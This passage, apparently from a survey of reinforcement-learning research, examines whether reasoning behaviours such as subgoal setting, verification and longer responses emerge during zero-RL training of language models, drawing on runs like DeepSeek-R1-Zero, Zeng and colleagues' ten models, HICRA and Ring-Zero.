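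What counts as a subgoal can decide a result. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which tests the use of written feedback in reinforcement learning, defines subgoal setting as splitting a complex problem into smaller, manageable subtasks. A list of numbered steps could fit that definition. The paper takes problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning, uses GPT-4o to mark each behaviour as present or absent in the correct responses, and calls the average the behaviour's contribution to success. If numbered steps count as subgoals, a model that numbers its steps in every response will score close to 100 per cent, whether or not the numbering helps. Because the calculation leaves out wrong responses, it also cannot show whether subgoals are more common in correct responses than in wrong ones, which determines whether GRPO reinforces them.

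Subgoal setting is equally hard to separate from backward chaining. Gandhi and colleagues illustrate backward chaining with "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by...", which also names an intermediate target. Because they ask about each behaviour separately, such a sentence can count as both. Pardinas and colleagues have to choose one. Zeng and colleagues have no category for backward chaining, so their judge may label the sentence a subgoal or leave it out. *Critique-GRPO* classes subgoal setting as planning but backward chaining as self-reflection, so a single sentence could count towards both. Working back from the goal is a common way to find a subgoal, so separate rates for the two behaviours partly reflect how a judge handles the overlap.

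Chen and colleagues object to any fixed categories because such categories let researchers find only what they were already looking for. They instead have a language model compare traces from two models, propose features that distinguish them, and add more whenever the resulting classifier makes a mistake. This method found habits that the four categories miss. For example, one model trained for coding wrote Python functions to solve about a fifth of the mathematics problems. The method is not entirely open-ended, because its prompt gives the same four behaviours as examples.

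### How far annotators agree

Neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Pardinas and colleagues report how often their judges agree with human readers. Zeng and colleagues reviewed their judge's labels by hand, but describe examples instead of giving a rate. Chen and colleagues ran their method five times and got largely the same set of features each time, which is evidence of consistency but doesn't rule out a mistake that the judge repeats in every run.

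Lee and colleagues give the most detailed figures. Four of them annotated 31 traces, with two working independently on each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and scores above 0.8 usually count as reliable. Alpha was 0.89 for node labels and 0.92 for links. However, the annotators had designed the scheme themselves, and one of them had divided the traces into nodes before the annotation began. Outsiders might agree less and might divide the traces differently.

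The annotators most often disagreed about whether a node was reasoning or something else. For example, when a sentence proposed using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates, one annotator labeled it reasoning and the other labeled it planning. The distinction between planning and reasoning is also what separates a subgoal from an ordinary step.

Language models did less well on the links. Lee and colleagues scored them against the human annotations with F1, which penalises both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1. The best models reached 0.87 for nodes but only 0.65 for links. When the researchers instead corrected 30 machine-made annotations, the scores were 0.91 for nodes and 0.87 for links. Some of this improvement may arise because people correcting a draft may leave doubtful labels alone.

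A judge can score well overall and still perform poorly on rare labels. Suppose that 10 steps in 1,000 set a subgoal. A judge that finds all ten but mislabels 1 per cent of the other 990 will report about 20 subgoals, half of them wrong. Pardinas and colleagues found an increase from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of steps, which is nine steps in 1,000, so errors on this scale would matter.

Errors in measurement largely cancel out of a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same throughout training, but they can change because training also changes how a model writes. Late in one run, Gandhi and colleagues saw a model stop writing remarks such as "which is too high" and try one combination after another until it reached the target. A judge that looks for such remarks would report less verification, even if the model was still comparing every result with the target.

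## How subgoal setting changes during training runs

The best-known account of reasoning behaviours appearing during training is about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its counts mostly measure how often the model reconsiders its reasoning. Evidence about subgoals comes from later training runs, most of them on much smaller models.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer (or, in programming, code that passed a set of tests) and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The prompt told the model to think before answering but gave no advice on how.

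According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. On MATH, a dataset of problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, the model soon solved over 90 per cent of problems at the three easiest levels. Its accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

In a supplement on the model's "self-evolution", DeepSeek reports how often the model used ten reflective words chosen by three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

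A change in the length limit could also explain the timing of the spikes. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. A model that can write longer answers can use "wait" more often without having learned anything new about when to reconsider. Responses had also been growing throughout the run, which would by itself raise the counts of words common in mathematics, such as "but" and "evaluate".

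None of the ten words marks a subgoal, and neither does the run's most famous passage, in which the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, rearranges, squares again, and later interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts over, and in the lines DeepSeek published, it repeats the first squaring and proposes to square again. The model has reconsidered its work but has not yet named a new intermediate target. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that reflective language can become much more common under an outcome reward, but what it shows about decomposition is weak.

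### Ten base models trained the same way

Zeng and colleagues tested whether similar behaviours appear in smaller models and in models from other developers. They applied zero RL to ten base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, six of them from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The model wrote eight answers per problem and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. They gave no reward for format, because weak base models often reach the right answer in the wrong format. They also left out the division by length that can favour long wrong answers.

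They matched problem difficulty to the model. When they gave Mistral-7B the hard set, it produced too few correct answers to learn from, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. This fits the theoretical results on training problems, in which a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no useful signal.

During training, GPT-4o judged the models' responses to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table below shows the changes in subgoal setting alongside each model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests. It leaves out Qwen-2.5-14B and Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, which also became more accurate.

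| Base model | Training problems | Average accuracy (%) | Change in behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1 → 20.9 | Subgoal setting up four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also up |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5 → 36.1 | As for Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3 → 55.2 | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9 → 61.9 | Common from the start, little change |
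| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6 → 22.0 | Enumeration and verification up three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3 → 29.2 | Enumeration and verification up three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6 → 49.6 | Verification and backtracking from near 0% to about 50% |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 5.3 → 18.6 | Rare throughout |

Subgoal setting rose sharply only in the two smallest models and changed little in those that already worked step by step. But accuracy rose in every model. Qwen-2.5-7B gained about 15 points with hardly any change in its behaviours, and Mistral-7B gained 13 points although the judge seldom found any of the four behaviours. A model can evidently improve a lot from this training without starting to plan.

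The larger models may show no change partly because subgoal setting is counted at most once per response, so a model that already sets a subgoal in nearly every response can hardly score higher.

### What rose in the two smallest models

If the share of responses with subgoals rose fourfold, it was above zero and at most 25 per cent before training, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. So unless the judge's early labels were all mistakes, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B already set subgoals in some responses before training.

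The increase could still overstate how much the models' habits changed, because some base models often fail to attempt a problem. Zeng and colleagues print several examples. Asked for the angle between two lines, the base DeepSeek-Math-7B replied that it was not sure what the question meant. Mistral-Small-24B answered one problem with only the words "Step-by-step solution:" and a fragment of a formatting marker. If a base model makes a real attempt at three problems in ten and sets a subgoal in half of those attempts, the judge will find subgoals in 15 per cent of responses. If training then teaches the model to attempt every problem, and it still sets a subgoal in half of them, the figure will more than triple to 50 per cent, even though the model's way of solving problems has not changed.

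The prompt may also have contributed. For both small models, it ended with "Let's think step by step", and the judge's instructions define subgoal setting as breaking a problem into "smaller, manageable steps", so a model that only gets better at following the prompt will score higher.

Two responses written after training show how broad the label "subgoal setting" is. Qwen-2.5-0.5B was asked to find the least integer greater than 2023 whose digits add up to 17. It listed three steps: add up the digits of 2023, find the smallest larger integer whose digits add up to 17, and determine the least integer that meets the criteria. The last two steps both restate the question, and the list did not narrow the search. The model then tried the integers from 2041 upwards until it reached the correct answer, 2069.

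Qwen-2.5-1.5B, by contrast, set a real subgoal. Asked to find every linear function f that exceeds its inverse by 44 everywhere, it proposed to work out the inverse first and then substitute it into the condition, which is hard to use until the inverse is known. Under the judge's broad definition, both responses would probably count as subgoal setting.

Most of the responses that the judge read were also wrong. Even after training, Qwen-2.5-0.5B solved only 8.9 per cent of the OlympiadBench problems, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B solved 21 per cent. The subgoal figures therefore mainly describe wrong answers, and we cannot tell from them whether subgoals were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

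The rise in verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B is easier to accept as real. In one example, the trained model substitutes a candidate value into an equation, finds that the equation does not hold, writes "Let's try another possibility" and goes on to the right answer. Zeng and colleagues describe this as reflection emerging "from scratch". However, the base model may already have verified and backtracked on rare occasions, even though the share of sampled responses that did so was near zero. The work on parity showed how quickly a reward can make a rare kind of answer common.

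### Reliable execution first, then more varied planning

Wang and colleagues, who devised the strategic grams described earlier, tracked planning and execution tokens separately during the training of eight models, some of which also accept images. They report two overlapping phases. In the first, the model becomes reliable at calculation, substitution and other routine steps. In the second, it uses a wider range of planning phrases, which they credit for most of the later gains in accuracy.

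The evidence for the first phase is that the *perplexity* of execution tokens falls steeply early in training and then levels off. Perplexity is low when a model gives the text a high probability. The measure for the second phase is *semantic entropy*, which shows how evenly a model spreads its use over the different strategic grams. It is the sum of −p log p over all the phrases, where p is a phrase's share of all strategic grams. A model that uses four phrases equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that uses eight equally often has 3 bits.

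Semantic entropy rises steadily during training in the Qwen models and after a delay in Llama-3.1-8B, while the variety of routine steps that follow a given planning phrase stays about the same. Wang and colleagues argue that the reward explains why routine accuracy improves before planning. One arithmetic slip ruins an answer however good the plan is, so improving routine accuracy raises the reward more at first. Once slips are rare, better plans raise it more. Consistent with this, the first phase was short or absent in models that were already strong, such as the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B.

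These measurements are only indirect evidence for the account. Low perplexity means that a model is confident, but it may still be wrong. The execution tokens include everything outside the strategic grams, so part of the early fall may come from the model settling into a format. Semantic entropy does not measure how many plans a model makes. It stays the same if the model uses every phrase twice as often, and a new way of writing "therefore" counts as much as a new way of stating a subgoal.

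Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose one cause for each failed answer from a list of four, then grouped the causes into planning errors and all others. Planning errors fell more than other errors in every model they show, and in Qwen2.5-7B the other errors did not fall at all. This supports the importance of planning but does not fit well with a first phase devoted to execution, which one would expect to reduce calculation errors early. Wang and colleagues suggest that better execution could not produce correct answers while the plans were still wrong. Allowing only one cause per answer may also have affected the counts. When an answer contains both a bad plan and a miscalculation, fixing the plan leaves the miscalculation as the cause, which raises the count of other errors.

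### Paying extra for planning phrases

If planning is what limits a model, it should help to concentrate the training signal there. Wang and colleagues tried this with a method called Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA). It takes the advantage A that GRPO gives to every token in an answer and changes it for planning tokens only:

planning token: A + 0.2 × |A|

HICRA builds on a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With 4 correct answers out of 16, the advantage is +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. HICRA raises these to +0.90 and −0.20 for planning tokens, which reinforces them more in correct answers and penalizes them less in wrong ones.

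Any extra planning language in a HICRA run is at least partly a direct effect of the reward, so it is not emergent in the same sense as the planning language in the GRPO runs. HICRA rewards the model for writing phrases on the list, even if they have nothing to do with success. Suppose that such a phrase appears in two of the four correct answers and six of the twelve wrong ones. Under GRPO the advantages cancel: 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. Under HICRA they add up to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = +0.6, so the phrase becomes more common.

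HICRA does seem to improve accuracy. It scored higher than GRPO in 34 of 38 comparisons, across five text models with six tests each and two vision models with four tests each. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gains ranged from 2.3 to 6.1 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, there were small gains on four tests and losses of 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two.

The evidence that planning explains HICRA's results is weaker. For Qwen2.5-7B, the comparison includes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a separate zero RL project that gives no bonus for planning phrases. Its scores are identical to HICRA's on four of the six tests, higher on one and lower on one. Wang and colleagues also compared HICRA with a bonus for unpredictability on every token, which made responses longer and did not consistently improve accuracy. This is evidence against encouraging variety indiscriminately. A closer test of the planning explanation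 would give the same bonus to equally common phrases that have no role in planning.

Wang and colleagues call the reasoning hierarchy emergent in their title, but they argue that the base model absorbs it in pretraining from human-written solutions, which already separate strategy from routine work, and that reinforcement learning rediscovers it because it helps solve problems. This is close to the elicited account. It is a reasonable reading of their curves, but they did not vary the pretraining data, so the curves would look much the same if the model had built the hierarchy during reinforcement learning.

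### Numbered steps in a trillion-parameter model

In *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues describe a much larger run. They started from Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The reward again depended on a correct answer and a correct format, and the model wrote 16 answers to each question. As training went on, they raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. After this stage the model solved 89.1 per cent of AIME 2024, compared with 71.2 per cent for a 104-billion-parameter model they trained in the same way.

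The later stages are not zero RL in the strict sense. Tang and colleagues sampled solutions from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one for each question and had the model edit it to remove redundancy. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these edited solutions and resumed reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning gave the model solutions to imitate, though no human wrote them. If the edited solutions contained numbered steps, fine-tuning would have made them more common whether or not they helped.

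The model began to divide its traces under headings such as "Step 1:" and "Step 2:". Tang and colleagues interpret these as "localized forward planning", in which the model sets the aim of the next passage before writing it. They also suggest that future training methods could treat numbered steps as larger units of action. With the smaller model, they had needed a hand-designed reward to obtain structured formatting and self-verification. They conclude that such aids become unnecessary at a large enough scale.

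A heading can state a plan or just be a label, and the examples in *Ring-Zero* include both. In one example, the model is finding the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank. The first heading, "Understanding the Geometry", names no target, but in the text beneath it the model explains that it needs to calculate the area of a circular segment and multiply it by the length of the tank. That sentence is a subgoal with or without the heading. In another trace, heading number 20 is "Genius Idea", followed by a claim about a chessboard puzzle that the model thinks it remembers. A program that counts numbered headings would find one in each passage, although only the first passage contains a plan.

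Some headings do meet the definition of subgoal setting, because they name a definite task before the model carries it out. In a probability problem, the model uses one heading to say it will check that the probabilities add up to 1, and another to say it will test the result at the origin. However, these tasks are checks and not parts of the solution.

There are also simpler reasons for a model to number its steps. The prompt asked it to "reason step by step", and numbered solutions are common in textbooks and on websites. The smaller model's training does not favour the planning interpretation either. If numbered steps improved accuracy, the outcome reward should have reinforced them in that model too, provided it sometimes wrote them. It needed a separate reward, which suggests that it very rarely numbered its steps or that doing so was not associated with correct answers.

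Tang and colleagues measured whether the traces were easy to follow by having a language model compare them with traces from four other reasoning models on 90 AIME problems. The judge usually preferred Ring-Zero's. This is evidence that the traces are clearly presented, but numbered headings would make them clearer even if Ring-Zero wrote each heading without planning the next.

### Counts from other runs in 2026

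Pardinas and colleagues found that subgoal setting in Apriel-Reasoner rose from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of steps, a modest rise compared with the jump in Zeng and colleagues' small models. Because the measure is a share of steps, longer traces alone cannot explain the rise.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, counted two other behaviours, reflection and transitions to a new approach, in Qwen3-4B trained in different ways. One method only lowered the probability of wrong answers, and it computed each update with the question removed from the model's input. After 20 updates, the model wrote 14.9 times as many transitions and 6.5 times as many reflections as before, far more than after 25 updates of ordinary GRPO. It reached 86 per cent accuracy in a third of the training steps that standard reinforcement learning needed, but its responses eventually became so long that they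 hindered further training.

No update in that method reinforced a correct answer, so the model cannot have learned to reflect by being rewarded for good examples. Making its usual wrong answers less likely was enough to make it reflect, and it is hard to see how 20 such updates could have taught it this from nothing. Tan and colleagues therefore describe the method as activating knowledge the model already has.

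Tan and colleagues' starting point probably makes their result less surprising. Before training, their Qwen3-4B scored 23.1 per cent on AIME 2024. That is close to the 21.3 per cent that Wang and colleagues report for a version of Qwen3-4B whose long reasoning can be switched on and off, tested with it off. They report only 9.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base. Tan and colleagues therefore seem to have started from a model that had already learned to write long reasoning traces in another mode. If so, the 20 updates may have done little more than switch that mode back on.

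### Reading a curve without a control

A training curve can show that a behaviour became more common, and when. The order of events is useful evidence. For example, if the variety of planning phrases had risen before execution became reliable, that would count against the two-phase account. But the curve alone cannot identify the cause, because much else changes during the run. In R1-Zero, the length limit doubled at about the time "wait" became frequent. In Zeng and colleagues' runs, some models were still learning to answer the question.

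A simultaneous rise in accuracy and subgoal setting is weak evidence that subgoals improve accuracy. Training could make a model better at arithmetic and, separately, better at following an instruction to work in steps. Accuracy and subgoal setting would then both rise, and their curves may match closely, even if the subgoals contributed nothing. To separate these effects, one could train the same base model on the same problems with a reward for format alone. If subgoals became just as common, the reward for correct answers would not be needed to explain them.

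Another approach is to keep the reward and change the starting model. Gandhi and colleagues did this when they compared Qwen and Llama on Countdown, and Zeng and colleagues did it with Mistral-Small-24B. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 100 or 500 steps on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, then applied the same reinforcement learning they had used on the base model. Both fine-tuned models began with higher accuracy than the base model but ended with lower accuracy and shorter responses. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, enumeration, verification and backtracking all peaked at lower levels than in the base model's run. After 500 steps, enumeration and verification declined late in training.

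They repeated the experiment with a general collection of instructions and responses. After reinforcement learning, the model's average accuracy was 49.6 per cent without fine-tuning, 44.6 per cent with 20 steps of fine-tuning, and 34.0 per cent with 4,000 steps.

The same reward therefore produced different amounts of verification in the same model, depending on what the model had imitated beforehand. Short solutions rarely contain a check or a change of approach, so fine-tuning on them probably made these moves rarer in the answers used for GRPO training. This supports the view that the reward amplifies habits the model can already produce. However, Zeng and colleagues report the effect for checking, backtracking and working through cases, which doesn't establish whether subgoal setting responds in the same way.

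## Why responses grow longer during training, and whether decomposition is the cause

During zero RL, responses usually grow longer as accuracy rises, and *DeepSeek-R1* interprets this as the model learning to use more "thinking time". To measure the growth, Liu and colleagues gave the same 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. Correct responses averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206, an increase of about eight times in both cases. Decomposition is one possible cause, because breaking a problem into parts takes extra words. But there are several others, and most of them would lengthen responses even if the model never set a subgoal.

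### Selection of longer traces

Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's traces break the problem into parts and always reach the right answer, while the rest answer directly and are right half the time. If the developer keeps only the correct traces and trains the model to imitate them, the share that decompose rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18 per cent. Two more rounds raise it to 31 and then 47 per cent. If a decomposing trace has 1,000 tokens and a direct one has 200, the average length rises from 280 tokens to 576, although neither kind of trace has become longer.

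Tsilivis and colleagues analysed this process for parity, where the odds of a worked answer double in each round. More generally, each round multiplies the odds of a longer trace by the success rate of longer traces divided by that of shorter ones. This ratio is 2 in the example. If decomposing traces were right 60 per cent of the time instead of always, the ratio would be 1.2, and three rounds would raise their share only from 10 to 16 per cent. If they were right less often than direct answers, responses would get shorter.

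In one of their experiments, a small transformer had to find the parity of 50 numbers after pretraining on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples showed the intermediate steps. GRPO lengthened its most likely response from 1 token to 50 and raised its accuracy from chance to 100 per cent. When they started GRPO too early in pretraining, however, responses could grow longer without the model learning to solve the task.

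Tsilivis and colleagues saw a more complicated pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, which they first fine-tuned on school word problems with worked solutions for only 5 per cent of the examples. Under GRPO, the model soon matched the accuracy of one fine-tuned with worked solutions for every example, and it wrote similar solutions. Selection explains this phase well, but accuracy and length kept rising, and the later responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that the model was by then drawing on its pretraining data.

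If selection causes the growth, the growth should also depend on the training problems, because training favors longer answers only where they succeed more often. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on questions about science, charts and diagrams, and its responses got shorter. When they added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning, the responses got longer. Zeng and colleagues also found that Qwen-2.5-7B wrote shorter responses after training on their easiest problems.

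### Dividing the loss by length

Standard GRPO divides by response length, which can also make responses longer. In a group with 4 correct answers out of 16, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. This works out to about −0.0012 per token if the answer has 500 tokens. If it has 2,000, the penalty per token is a quarter of that, about −0.0003.

Suppose a model is stuck after 500 tokens and has no chance of solving the problem. It can give a wrong answer immediately or ramble on to 2,000 tokens first. Because the penalty is divided by the length of the response, stopping early brings four times the penalty per token, so the update makes rambling more likely even though it never helps. When the model already has the right answer, dividing by length favors short responses, because each token of a short correct answer gets a larger bonus than each token of a long one.

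Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not include it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with standard GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Responses grew along with the reward in each run, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this later growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without reducing accuracy.

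It is uncertain how much this bias contributed to R1-Zero's eightfold growth, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a unit and shows no division by length. Responses can also grow without this bias. Zeng and colleagues gave every token in a group the same weight, and responses still grew in nine of their ten models.

Tang and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect. In tests on their 104-billion-parameter model, responses grew without the division and stayed the same length with it. They therefore left it out of the first stage of Ring-Zero's training to encourage long reasoning, and restored it later to stop the growth.

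The two teams agree that responses can grow without the division, and disagree only about what the division does. Both results are possible because the division weakens the update on every token of a long response, whether the response is right or wrong. This reduces the penalty for long wrong answers, which lengthens responses, but it also reduces the reward for long correct answers, which holds length down. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the net effect depends on accuracy, and that responses tend to lengthen when most answers are wrong and to shorten when most are right. The small model that Liu and colleagues trained probably failed more often than Tang and colleagues' much larger one, which would explain the different results, although neither team tested this.

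Without division by response length, the training signal for long responses is not weakened, so responses grow wherever longer ones succeed more often. Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to longer responses accumulating more credit. This explanation is incomplete, because long wrong responses also accumulate larger penalties.

Changing one factor in the loss can lengthen responses by half or more. Liu, Yin and colleagues studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves whole responses out of an update if their probability has changed too much. In their setting it left out more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominated the update, and dividing each response's loss by its length favoured the short ones. They cancelled the division by multiplying the loss by the length. On their validation problems, the average response rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Base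 and from 6,757 to 11,014 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 11.8 to 14.7 per cent for the smaller model and from 76.7 to 83.6 per cent for the larger one.

### Raising the token limit

The length and accuracy of R1-Zero's responses both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* nevertheless attributes the growth in length "solely" to the model's own adaptation.

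A response that reaches the limit usually breaks off before giving an answer, and so counts as wrong. If 10 per cent of responses were hitting the old limit and would have averaged 45,000 tokens without it, doubling the limit would add about 1,200 tokens to the average length before any update to the model. Some of those responses can then reach a correct answer, and later updates reinforce them. R1-Zero's responses had been growing steadily before step 8,200, so the higher limit explains the jump but not the whole trend.

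Tang and colleagues doubled their limit on response length every 800 training steps. They also separately trained two models, with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The model with the higher limit wrote responses nearly twice as long on average but earned only slightly more reward. If the extra length had gone mainly to problems that needed more reasoning steps, one would expect a clearer gain. They conclude that the model became wordier on all problems alike.

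### Growth on questions the model already answers

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) found that a model's responses grew longer during training even on questions it had answered correctly in every attempt at the start. Such questions contribute nothing to the GRPO update. If responses lengthened because harder problems need more steps, they should have stayed short on these easy questions. Responses also grew longer on test questions, which were not used in training. The paper calls this effect *length shift*.

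They also counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce a new stretch of reasoning. These became more common both on questions the model always solved and on questions it solved less than 60 per cent of the time, though the rise was larger on the hard ones. They attribute the rise on easy questions to the model using the same parameters for both. On this account, training on hard problems reinforces reconsidering, the model then reconsiders on easy problems too, and each "wait" starts another passage. Responses to the easy questions cannot have grown because the model needed to break those questions into parts, since it already solved them every time.

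Tang and colleagues observed something similar, which they call *length inertia*. Responses kept growing on questions that the model got right at the first attempt. This evidence is weaker if they chose new questions in each batch, as their description suggests. A better model gets harder questions right at the first attempt, so the average length could rise even if the response to each question stayed the same length. Wu, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their questions at the start.

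They also devised a method to counter the shift. When every answer in a group is correct, the method cuts any response longer than the group's average plus three standard deviations down to that length. In a group of 32 with an average of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 300, a response of 2,500 tokens would be cut to 1,900. If the cut removes the answer, the response counts as wrong and gets an advantage of −5.57, while the other 31 get +0.18 each. Such cuts affected only about 0.5 per cent of responses but contributed to a large reduction in length.

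### Repetition and failure to stop

Some of the added length contains no reasoning. Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses that hit the length limit and the average length of those that stopped normally. In most of their models, fewer than 5 per cent of responses hit the limit, and the rest grew steadily longer. Mistral-7B hit the limit much more often, and when the researchers read its responses, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. A graph of average length would not have shown this.

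Format rules can also make responses longer. Tang and colleagues tried a format reward that required markers around the reasoning but did not require the response to end after the answer. Length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model kept adding garbled text after its answer. They fixed this by giving credit only to responses that stopped properly. Strict rules can also lengthen responses. When Zeng and colleagues penalised answers that were not in a box, Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew quickly early in training without becoming more accurate.

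### Whether length and reasoning behaviours rise together

Zeng and colleagues measured both length and behaviours, and argue that changes in the behaviours account well for changes in the length of normally stopped responses. The evidence is mixed when one compares their models:

| Base model | Response length | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Rose | Subgoal setting up four- to fivefold; verification and enumeration also up |
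| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Rose from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens | Enumeration and verification up three- to fourfold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B | Rose slowly | Little change |
| Mistral-7B | Rose, with many responses hitting the limit | Rare throughout |

Only the two smallest Qwen models combined a clear increase in length with a clear increase in subgoal setting.

Even where length and behaviours rise together, the added length could be causing the rise in behaviours. Zeng and colleagues count whether a behaviour appears at least once in a response, and a longer response has more chances to include it. If every stretch of 100 tokens has a 5 per cent chance of containing a check, a 300-token response has a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 1,200-token response has a 46 per cent chance. The count more than triples although the model checks its work no more often per token. The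 rise in DeepSeek-Math-7B is about this large, so its fourfold growth in length might explain most of it.

The same counting rule can also hide a real connection between response length and decomposition, since the number of subgoals within each response could have risen even though the curves for Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B are flat.

Longer responses often contain reflection, so Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection is associated with accuracy. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 more responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison cannot show that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

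### Rewarding length directly

In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewarding longer responses would improve the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that answers questions about images. They added 0.001 to the reward for every token, so 1,000 extra tokens added as much reward as a correct answer. Responses became much longer but accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that length alone doesn't improve reasoning. Asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model listed one relation after another ("The giraffe is not above the person") until it ran out of space.

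Without the length reward, the same model's responses became shorter during training, yet its accuracy on a spatial reasoning test rose from 55.6 to 66.0 per cent. One of the short responses contained a plan to find which of two objects was closer to the camera by measuring the distance to each, followed by the answer, with no measurements. A judge with a loose definition could count this plan as subgoal setting, so subgoals can appear in a response that has become shorter and contains almost no reasoning.

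When Zhou and colleagues trained the base version of the model with a reward for correct answers but none for length, its responses first got shorter, because it stopped writing web-page code, and then grew longer as accuracy rose. When they rewarded length directly, this brought no improvement. Other evidence also suggests that length alone does not improve performance. Gandhi and colleagues obtained no comparable benefit from training on long traces of meaningless placeholder tokens, and some opening words lengthen a base model's responses without making them more accurate.

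### The best length for a trained model

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three models with penalties of different strengths for long responses, keeping the training problems and number of steps the same within each set. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7 per cent of problems with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty solved 19.5 per cent with responses of over 12,000. The pattern also appeared in programming, but was weaker in Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised ones or slightly better.

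Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most frequent answer was correct more often with longer responses, even where ordinary accuracy did not improve. Longer reasoning also gave individual attempts more opportunity to go wrong. An invented example with two problems shows how the two measures can diverge. At medium length, a model gets the first problem right in 9 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, with one wrong answer to the second appearing 5 times. Its accuracy is 60 per cent, and its most frequent answer is right only on the first problem. At greater length, it gets 6 and 4 attempts right, and its wrong answers to the second problem are all different. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but its most frequent answer is now right on both problems.

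How much length helps also depends on the problem. In the last stage of Ring-Zero's training, Tang and colleagues taught the model to reason at three lengths on request. On AIME 2026, its accuracy was 68.8 per cent with short responses (2,353 tokens on average), 90.8 per cent with medium ones (8,085) and 91.4 per cent with long ones (20,817). Going from medium to long added almost nothing on AIME, but it raised accuracy from 74.1 to 78.4 per cent on the February 2026 round of HMMT, another mathematics competition.

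Wu, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that much of the length of some reasoning models' responses is unnecessary. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which solved 55.1 per cent of AIME 2024 problems with an average of 13,088 tokens. After training with their method and a limit of 8,000 tokens, it solved 62.6 per cent with an average of 4,903. Part of the gain comes from further reinforcement learning, because a comparison model trained with another variant of GRPO reached 57.6 per cent with 9,983 tokens. Too tight a limit can lower accuracy, though. A 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72.4 to 65.3 per cent with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

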